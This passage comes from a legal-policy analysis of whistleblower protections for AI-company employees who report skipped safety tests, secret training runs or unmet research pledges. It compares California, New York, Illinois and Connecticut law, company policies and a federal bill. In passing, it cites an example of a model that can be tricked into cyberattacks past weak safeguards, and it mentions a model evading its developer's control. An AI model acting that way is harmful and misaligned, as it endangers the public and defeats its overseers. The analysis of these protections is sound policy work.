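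The organizations must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on matters such as their methods, funding and governance, not on what they found at a developer. The law also doesn't create a channel for employees' reports or protect people who make them. An organization with a state designation remains private, just as an accountant with a state license isn't a state official. A report to it is therefore probably neither internal nor governmental.

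The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls on an AI system comply with California law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor must say whether the company has followed the internal safety standards covered by the audit, and must disclose any important gaps in the access it was given.

That report goes to the company, not to the state. Federal law sometimes requires financial auditors to tell the SEC about an illegal act at a listed company if its board doesn't deal with it. AB 1405 has no such rule, so an employee who tells a registered auditor about a skipped test can't assume the attorney general will hear of it.

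The registry will offer her an indirect route, because anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the Government Operations Agency through its website. Suppose the tester tells an auditor that nobody ran the test, and the audit report still says that the company followed its framework. She could report the auditor for violating AB 1405. Section 1102.5 would protect her from her own employer, because she would be reporting to a government agency and the section covers violations by third parties. But she could use this route only if the company had been audited, which SB 53 doesn't require.

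Illinois law is more favorable to employees who tell an auditor directly. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered reports to a supervisor in an organization that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. An outside auditor normally has such a contract, so an employee who tells the head of the audit team could be protected, while one who tells a junior auditor might not be. The employee must still believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger.

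### Are the evaluators' own staff protected?

AB 1405 prohibits a registered auditor from retaliating against an employee who reports the auditor's own violations of that law to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the registry. It doesn't expressly let the employee sue. The consequences it lists are removal from the registry, after a chance to fix the problem, and referral to the authorities.

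This doesn't cover an auditor's employee who reports that a developer skipped a test. If the skipped test violated SB 53, section 1102.5 would bar the audit firm from firing her for reporting it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have forbidden auditors to disclose confidential information except in certain circumstances. The final version dropped this ban, so the contract between the auditor and the developer will usually set the limits on disclosure.

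The larger threat to evaluators comes from the developer. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even for taking part in a government investigation, so a developer can end an evaluator's access to its models for truthfully answering the attorney general's questions. Sayidali and colleagues add that researchers who test models without an invitation also risk being sued.

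CAARA and the False Claims Act protect contractors, but neither is much use to an evaluator who has found only that a developer broke its safety framework.

### Going to the press

In 2007 two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's controls over financial reporting. Boeing fired them for breaking its policy on talking to the media. They argued that they had "caused" information to reach Congress, one of the recipients listed in Sarbanes-Oxley, because a news story might reach it. In *Tides v. Boeing Co.* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected this argument and ruled for Boeing. A court could reject a similar argument from an employee who tells a rival or an evaluator in the hope that the news will reach a regulator.

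Section 1102.5 doesn't list the press either, and LawAI says SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. EU law protects some employees who go public, but only if they are reporting a breach of the rules it covers.

Federal employees have more freedom. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the law protected his disclosure. But he relied on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which doesn't cover private companies' employees.

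Private-sector employees have a right under federal labor law to join colleagues in speaking publicly about their pay and working conditions. That right rarely covers criticism of their employer's product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television station technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programs without mentioning their labor dispute. A court would view a leaflet about an untested model in much the same way, unless it was also about the employees' own safety at work.

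Anonymity may be the best protection for someone who talks to the press. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court refused to let Apple force news websites to reveal who had leaked its plans for an unreleased product. Such a ruling protects a source only if the company doesn't identify her in another way, such as by checking who opened a file.

### Lawful ways to reach the same people

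The safest person for an employee to tell first is her own lawyer. The trade secret immunity covers that conversation if she is seeking to report a suspected violation of law, and attorney-client privilege normally keeps it confidential. The lawyer can work out whether the broken promise violates any law and send a report to the right agency, but can't make it lawful to give the secret to a rival.

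A regulator can do more, because it can act in public. If California's attorney general sued her company for falsely claiming that it had paused training, the two rivals would learn of it from the complaint. But a regulator can't simply pass her report on. A federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

In case B, the developers could have avoided most of the problem when they made their agreement, because disclosing a trade secret with the owner's consent isn't misappropriation. Each company could have agreed to let its employees tell a named monitor if the company starts a training run early, and to let the monitor tell the other developers. The agreement could have limited these reports to the run's date and approximate size, so that nobody would have to reveal how the company trains its models. An independent monitor would also be safer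 than direct messages between competitors, which could create antitrust problems.

The agreement should also forbid retaliation and say that employees can enforce that promise themselves. California lets a third party enforce a contract made for her benefit, but courts don't assume that a business contract was meant to benefit employees. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that a worker couldn't sue her employer's payroll company under the contract between the two businesses. Even a well-drafted clause might be unenforceable if the pause itself violated antitrust law.

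## Do companies' own whistleblowing policies protect reports of broken commitments?

A developer can promise its staff more protection than the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that forbid retaliation and let employees report a breach of a safety framework even if the breach is legal. But employees may struggle to enforce that promise in court, because most American employment contracts let the company dismiss them for any lawful reason.

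### What the policies cover

The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" among the safety concerns that staff may raise. This could help the tester in case A if the skipped test appears in that framework but not in the one OpenAI wrote for SB 53.

OpenAI might not investigate her report, however. It investigates misconduct, which includes "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies. The earlier version of its whistleblowing policy, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), covered any violation. If her report counts only as a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. A manager's decision to skip the test after a thorough discussion could pass that check, even though the company broke its promise.

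Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers only reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). This coverage is still useful because breaching the RSP doesn't by itself violate SB 53. Employees can report anonymously to the executive responsible for the RSP, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that executive.

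All five companies say they forbid retaliation, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI haven't published full policies. The table draws partly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, and on the companies' answers in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

| Company | What is public | Breach of its safety framework | Reports outside the company | Contractors and former staff |
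|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Covered | Public authorities; the press only as EU law allows | Contractors everywhere; former staff only in the EU |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Covered | Public authorities | Both |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Covered, it says | Public authorities and, it says, the press in some cases | Both, it says |
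| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Rules in preparation | Public authorities | Both, it says |
| xAI | No policy | Covered only if it breaks the law | Regulators | Not stated |

The companies' own answers deserve some caution. When the Institute asked about disclosure to outsiders, such as journalists, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they broadly protect it. Yet OpenAI's policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct, and the Institute later gave Anthropic's published policy 0 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure. Google gave the same answer and scored 10, but outsiders can't check its internal policies.

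Meta told the Institute that it was preparing a way for employees to report breaches of its AI safety framework, anonymously if they wished. Its treatment of critics may discourage them from using it. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a book about the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

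None of the published policies appears to mention agreements with rivals like the one in case B. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", so an Anthropic engineer could report a breach of any promise made there. An OpenAI engineer could report the secret training run as a safety concern, which OpenAI's policy defines broadly. She could tell a manager or a public authority, but telling the two rivals would count as leaking confidential information.

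The researcher in case C has a better argument at Google or Anthropic than at OpenAI. Google and Anthropic both told the Future of Life Institute that staff may report "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices", which describes a failure to deliver promised computing power quite well. OpenAI, whose pledge the case is based on, didn't select that option.

### The campaign to publish the policies

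AIWI began asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in July 2025, when only OpenAI had done so. By December, four of the six companies it tracked still hadn't published theirs. Transformer reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company.

Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed didn't know or understand their company's reporting system, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and a policy can't help employees who are afraid to ask about it. These comments are anonymous and don't come from a representative survey.

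OpenAI's 2026 policy at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI still found no appeal process in the policy and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

AIWI also warns against relying on internal channels, citing research that people who reported internally account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure probably overstates the danger. Three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had tried to raise the problem internally first, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if those reports were no riskier than others.

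### Can an employee enforce the policy?

AIWI says an internal policy gives employees enforceable rights only if the company explicitly grants those rights and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. In California, an employee might still argue that the policy became part of her contract, even though nobody signed it as one. Courts call this an implied contract.

The leading case is *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000). John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for 22 years when it eliminated his unit and dismissed him. Bechtel's written policies stated that it could dismiss employees at will, but they also set out layoff procedures. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find those procedures binding despite the at-will statement. It also noted that most courts don't let an implied promise override an at-will clause in a contract the employee signed.

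That point would hurt many AI workers, because signed at-will clauses are standard in the industry. An OpenAI employee could reply that although her contract lets the company dismiss her without a good reason, the policy forbids dismissing her in retaliation for a report. OpenAI's wording supports her: "OpenAI will protect you from Retaliation for raising concerns in good faith." The company would answer that "at will" lets it dismiss her for any reason the law doesn't forbid. No reported decision appears to settle this for an AI company's policy, so she couldn't count on winning.

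She could also argue that she reasonably relied on the promise and was harmed as a result. Courts sometimes enforce a promise on that basis without a contract. Suppose she told the compliance team about a skipped test because the policy promised her protection, and the company fired her for it. Her reliance is easy to show, but the company would argue that it was unreasonable because she had signed an at-will clause. Anthropic might find that argument harder to make because, according to AIWI, Anthropic's policy describes internal reports of noncompliance as legally protected, although AIWI couldn't tell which law the policy refers to.

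A company can also withdraw its policy. Pacific Bell promised its managers in 1986 that it would find them other positions if their jobs disappeared, and canceled the promise six years later. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed this because the policy had lasted a reasonable time and the company had given reasonable notice. An employee who reported while her company's policy was in force would have a much better claim than one who reported after the company withdrew it.

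If she wins on either theory, she can recover lost pay and perhaps equity, but not punitive damages.

### When the promise of protection is false

A company may commit fraud if it promises to protect whistleblowers without intending to do so. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a man left his job in New York for one in Los Angeles after the new employer assured him the job was secure. He said the employer knew this was false. The California Supreme Court let him sue for fraud, which can bring punitive damages.

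An AI employee would similarly have to show that she took the job, stayed in it or made her report because of the false promise. A single act of retaliation wouldn't prove that the company had lied from the start. A memo telling managers to identify everyone who used the anonymous hotline would be much better evidence.

Customers and investors are less likely to have a claim. OpenAI says on its website that its policy "protects employees' rights to raise issues, including about AI safety", but few people choose a chatbot for that reason. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, who had promoted its ethics code, resigned for violating the company's standards. A federal appeals court rejected their suit in 2017 because such a code expresses a company's hopes and doesn't guarantee that everyone follows it. A specific claim, such as "we have never dismissed anyone for a safety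 report", would be easier to prove false.

A large developer could make its anti-retaliation promise more binding by putting it in the framework that SB 53 requires the developer to follow. Retaliation would then violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect any colleague who reported the retaliation.

### A clause for case B

The independent monitor suggested earlier would help the engineer in case B only if she could report to it safely. The three developers' agreement could guarantee that with this clause, which calls the monitor the Verifier:

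1. Anyone who works or has worked for a party, including as a contractor, may tell the Verifier if she reasonably believes that the party has started a training run covered by the pause.
2. She may disclose the run's start date, its approximate size and where to find its records. The party gives up any confidentiality or trade secret claim over that disclosure.
3. The party will not dismiss her, cancel her equity or otherwise harm her because of the report. If the report contributed to such harm, the party must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.
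4. She may enforce this clause in court and recover lost pay and equity. The clause overrides any at-will, confidentiality or arbitration term in her contract.
5. The party may not withdraw this protection for a breach that occurred during the pause.

Each developer should also put these terms in its contracts with its own staff, signed by an executive with authority to change the at-will terms. The engineer could then sue on her own contract, without proving that an agreement between three companies was meant to benefit her. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting outside evaluators and their employees too, so they would need the same terms.

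Suppose the engineer sees the secret run start and tells the verifier the date and the approximate number of chips. The verifier inspects the company's usage logs, as the agreement allows, and confirms her report. It tells the two rivals only that the company has started a covered run. If the company later fires her, she can sue for breach of contract without having to show that the run broke a law.

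The direct cost to the company would be modest. At the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic engineers, three years' lost pay and equity would come to about $1.7 million, far less than the cost of a large training run. Executives may worry more about losing control of their staff, but the clause covers only one kind of report and doesn't stop a company from dismissing someone for poor work. It should also bind all three developers, so that none bears the cost alone.

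Ganz and Koch point out that employees who lose their jobs may also lose their visas. A private contract can't change immigration law, but the developers could agree to keep a visa holder on paid leave until a court decides whether her claim has enough merit to continue.

Security is a more serious objection. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against whistleblower laws, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. The clause limits that risk by leaving out model weights and training methods. But the verifier would know about all three companies' training runs, which would make it attractive to hackers, so it should read the logs on each company's premises and keep no copies.

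Someone could also abuse the clause. A false report might lead both rivals to resume training, so the verifier should tell them nothing until it has checked the logs. An employee who expects to lose her job might file a report to protect herself, but she would be protected only if she reasonably believed that the run had started, and the company could still prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The developers might also choose a verifier that asks few questions. Giving each developer an equal say in the appointment would help, since each wants to know whether the other two are cheating.

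## Do newer state laws and pending federal bills reach further, and should they?

Legislators can protect employees without developers' consent, whereas a developer can withdraw its whistleblowing policy and its rivals may never sign a clause like the one for case B. New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on frontier AI since SB 53. New York and Illinois require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so employees can report a breach as a violation of law. Connecticut has no such requirement, so a breach there may not violate any law. The main federal bill would protect reports of serious danger in every state, but no bill before Congress appears to protect reports of a broken commitment as such.

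### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. Both laws state the central duty in the same words, requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and both use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first failure to comply with its framework and up to $3 million for each later violation.

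The RAISE Act doesn't ban retaliation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this among the main differences from SB 53. The omission matters less than it seems, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects reports of a violation of any law, and from January a breach of the framework will violate the act. The act also states that it doesn't limit rights or remedies under existing law. Section 740 covers individual contractors too, so a paid red-teamer could use it.

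New York employees won't get the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, and they will usually still have to tell their employer first. New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but a skipped test isn't a critical safety incident. An employee would do better to report it to the attorney general, who can sue over it.

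The RAISE Act's starting date could also leave some broken commitments uncovered. A company that skipped a promised test in November 2026, before the act took effect, didn't violate it. But if the company claims in January 2027 that it has always followed its framework, it may violate the act's ban on false statements, and an employee could report that instead.

### Illinois

Illinois has the most complete law of the three. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

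A developer that skips a promised test in 2027 therefore won't violate the framework duty, which won't yet be in effect. But Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't delay its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. An employee could probably report a company that falsely claimed in 2027 to have run the test, but not one that skipped it and said nothing.

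The act protects covered employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, as the National Law Review explains. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations of the AI act, according to BillTrack50. That amendment should help employees outside the safety team. It may also let them sue, which they can't do under the AI act because only the attorney general can enforce it.

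From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that California dropped from SB 53. The auditor must describe any material departure from the act's framework rules, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. A tester could tell the auditor about possible departures, and the state's general statute might protect her for doing so.

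Illinois could also make some voluntary federal guidance binding. A developer may choose to comply with the act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. If it declares that choice and then doesn't follow the document, it violates the act, even if the document was optional under federal law. The White House Accord probably wouldn't qualify, because the state can designate only documents that cover incident reporting, and none of the Accord's four measures does.

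### Connecticut

Connecticut's law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, doesn't require developers to have a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026), so a developer can break its own framework without violating this law.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It forbids a developer to have or enforce any "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows retaliation against them. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* describes this as a ban on retaliation, and legislators probably meant it as one, but a company that fired a tester for making such a report, without relying on any policy, could argue that it hadn't violated the law. The law also doesn't list the officials who may receive a report.

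The danger test is narrower than California's because Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include a model evading its developer's control. An employee who fears that a model will escape that control would have to explain what the model might do afterward.

By January 2027, large developers in Connecticut must have an anonymous internal channel for reporting danger. A developer that violates the whistleblower rules faces a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, paid to the state. The median Anthropic engineer earns about $1,000 in half a day, according to figures that Ganz and Koch cite. The attorney general can also seek a court order, which stays in force during an appeal and could worry a company much more than the penalty.

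| | Must a large developer follow its framework? | Can an employee report a breach? | Can she report a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes, whatever her job | Covered employees only; catastrophic risks |
| New York | From January 2027 | Yes, from then | Yes, whatever her job |
| Illinois | From January 2028 | Yes, from then | Yes, under the general Whistleblower Act |
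| Connecticut | No | Only if it violates another law | Covered employees only; catastrophic risks |

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. It would protect current and former employees, and independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be one of these:

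- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology

The bill calls the first two "AI violations", although the second needn't break any law. Employees could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, the attorney general or Congress. The bill doesn't cover reports to the press or watchdog groups.

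A whistleblower would complain to the Labor Department and could later go to federal court. The contributing-factor standard would apply, and she could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages. She would normally have six years to bring a claim, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. A company couldn't use a confidentiality or arbitration agreement to take these rights away.

### Which broken commitments would the bill cover?

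Promises about security fit best. Suppose a company has promised to keep its model weights on an isolated network, and an engineer finds a copy on an ordinary office server. She could report this as a security weakness without showing that anyone had stolen the weights or that the company had broken a law.

The bill would also protect employees who report their company's deception. An engineer in Texas who was fired for telling the FTC about it would have a federal claim, which the FTC Act doesn't give her. An OpenAI employee who told only her manager about a false statement to investors could also have a claim if the statement was about the company's AI. Neither Dodd-Frank nor Sarbanes-Oxley protects her now.

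If a broken promise violates no federal law and involves no security weakness, the employee has to rely on the danger test. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a company whose tests show that its new model can be tricked into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. An employee who told the government about the danger would have a good claim under the bill. SB 53's danger test might not cover her, because the damage in the example is tens of millions of dollars, not a billion, and a person directs the attacks.

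Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, want Congress to delete the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could claim that almost anything it had done was appropriate.

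A published safety framework could help with this problem. If a company wrote that models with certain capabilities need certain safeguards, then released such a model without them, an employee could argue that the company's response was inadequate by its own standard. The company could reply that it had found better safeguards, but it would have to explain why its framework specified different ones. Deleting the words would still help employees overall, because they would no longer have to prove anything about the response.

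A skipped test remains difficult, because a company can hardly fail to respond to a danger that the employee can't identify.

### Violations of state AI law

The bill's definition covers only violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill would therefore not protect an employee who reports a breach of California's framework requirements. They recommend adding violations of state AI laws to the definition, and adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list of those who can receive reports.

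This gap would matter more to a tester in Texas than to a colleague in San Francisco, whom section 1102.5 already protects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators wrote SB 53 to apply outside California, so the company may violate it by skipping a test in Texas. But neither Texas's whistleblower statute nor the federal bill would protect the Texas tester for reporting that violation alone. She would have to show that the company had also deceived someone or ignored a specific danger.

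Gitau and colleagues suggest other changes too. The bill doesn't protect someone who refuses an unlawful order, such as a tester told to sign off on a test that nobody ran. It also leaves out staff of independent evaluation organizations, who may have a contract with their employer but not with the developer. The bill contains no fine for retaliation, and the analysis proposes one of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation. Based on Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $680 million.

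### The bill's path through Congress

Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass.

In late September, Grassley also tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defense bill was still under negotiation at the start of December, and it isn't clear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment.

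If neither bill passes with these protections before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau and colleagues report, so Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. That may not hurt the proposal much, since its original Senate backers included three Democrats.

### Other federal bills, and the risk to state law

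Congress is also considering broader bills on frontier AI, some of which could override the state laws that make safety frameworks binding. The effect of such an override on an employee who reports a broken promise would depend on what replaced those laws.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to review each developer and tell the department within 72 hours about certain imminent risks. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

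If a federal law replaced SB 53's framework duty, it would have to require developers to follow their safety plans as well as publish them. Otherwise, skipping a test in the plan would no longer violate any AI law. Section 1102.5 would still protect California employees who report legal violations, but the skipped test might not count as one. A strong ban on retaliation in the same federal law wouldn't solve this unless it directly protected employees who report breaches of the plan.

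Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in November so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules, according to Politico's reporting as summarized by Lau and colleagues. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. The reported changes don't concern whistleblowers, but stricter state laws would remain in force, so employees could keep reporting violations of those laws.

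The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions, but Sayidali and colleagues praise it less fully than Grassley's bill. They think all the federal proposals do too little about agreements that discourage employees from speaking. A federal audit office found in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. The AI bills have no equivalent of the SEC's rule against such agreements, which led to an $18 million penalty in one case in fiscal year 2024.

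### Should a broken promise be enough?

Some advocates want the law to protect reports of broken commitments without requiring a violation or a danger. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning employer policies that stop staff from telling managers or the government about breaches of the company's public commitments, including promises made on its website or at an AI forum. The proposal would also bar employers from retaliating against people who make such reports.

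In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes expanding the federal bill's definition of an AI violation to include failures to follow internal safety and security protocols. Her proposal could cover rules that a company never published. She says it would have covered many of the concerns that AI employees took to the press, including OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

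The skipped test is a good argument for these proposals. The promised test is meant to show whether a model is dangerous, so under a danger standard, an employee may need its results before she can safely report that nobody ran it. If the law protected reports of broken commitments, she would only have to compare what the company promised with what it did. Employees can usually make that comparison much more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

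Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, opposed making protection depend on a company's own policies. They were responding to a 2025 draft report by a California working group, which had seemed to suggest that the law should protect reports of risky conduct only if the conduct violated company policy. They argued that such a law would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because a developer with no safety policy could ignore a serious danger and fire anyone who reported it. They recommended protecting reports of danger instead, under a standard like the one that already covers federal employees.

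They are right about a law that protects only reports of broken policies. But Wilson and colleagues also want to protect reports of danger and illegality, so a company couldn't escape scrutiny by promising nothing. They criticize the securities route for a similar reason, since an employee can't report a company for misleading investors about commitments it never made.

Companies might still promise less. After SB 53 made frameworks binding, OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their older safety policies separate from the documents they wrote for the law. If the law protected reports about every public commitment, companies couldn't avoid it by moving a promise to another document, but they might word their promises more vaguely. Under such a law, OpenAI's lawyers might have removed the 20 percent figure from its 2023 pledge, and then nobody could have shown how far the company fell short.

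But protecting employees who report a broken promise burdens a company much less than fining it for breaking the promise. The company could still break its commitment without being fined, as long as it didn't punish the employee who reported it. If it had already announced the change, the government would learn nothing new from her report. Companies also have other reasons to make promises, such as attracting customers and researchers, and California requires large developers to publish frameworks anyway. Some promises would probably become vaguer, but the public gains little from a promise that a company would make only if its employees couldn't report a breach.

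A more practical problem is that "public commitments" is too broad. A company might promise to publish a research paper by March or to use less electricity, and few people would want a whistleblower statute to cover every missed deadline. Employees would also need better protection when they disclose trade secrets, because the federal immunity applies only if they suspect a violation of law. Wilson and colleagues propose extending the immunity to significant risks to public welfare, but a broken promise doesn't always create such a risk.

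Congress could avoid much of this by protecting only reports about specific, written, public commitments on severe risks. The commitment would have to be in force when the company broke it, so companies could still change their plans openly. Employees could report to a manager or the government, and the trade secret immunity would cover those reports. An employee would need a reasonable belief that the company had broken the commitment, but wouldn't have to show that a law required it or that anyone was in danger. Reporting a broken commitment should be an additional ground for protection, so employees of companies with weak promises could still report dangers.

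### The cases under the new laws and proposals

In case A, a tester in New York will have a strong claim under section 740 if the company skips the test after 1 January 2027 and she tells her employer first. In Illinois she will not have a strong claim until 2028 unless the company lies about the test or releasing the model creates a specific danger. In Connecticut she would need evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation of another law. The federal bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had deceived its customers, but it might not if she reported only that the company had skipped the test.

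If the previous model had given effective help with making a biological weapon, she would have a good claim under the federal bill wherever she worked in the United States. The earlier results would identify a specific danger, and releasing a more capable model without tests or safeguards would be hard to describe as an appropriate response to it.

The engineer in case B gains little from the state laws unless her company put the pause in its framework. The federal bill would protect her for reporting the agreement itself if she reasonably believed it violated antitrust law. Unlike the existing antitrust whistleblower act, the bill doesn't require the violation to be a crime. But it wouldn't protect her for reporting only that her company broke the agreement. A law on public commitments wouldn't protect her either, because this promise was private.

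Case C shows most clearly what a law on broken commitments would add. None of the three states requires a framework to include a research budget, and the loss of future research isn't a specific danger. Under the narrower rule, the researcher could report that her company had publicly promised a share of its computing power for work on severe risks and hadn't delivered it. The company could still dispute how to calculate the share or when it was due, but she would keep her protection even if she was wrong about that, as long as her reading of the promise was reasonable.
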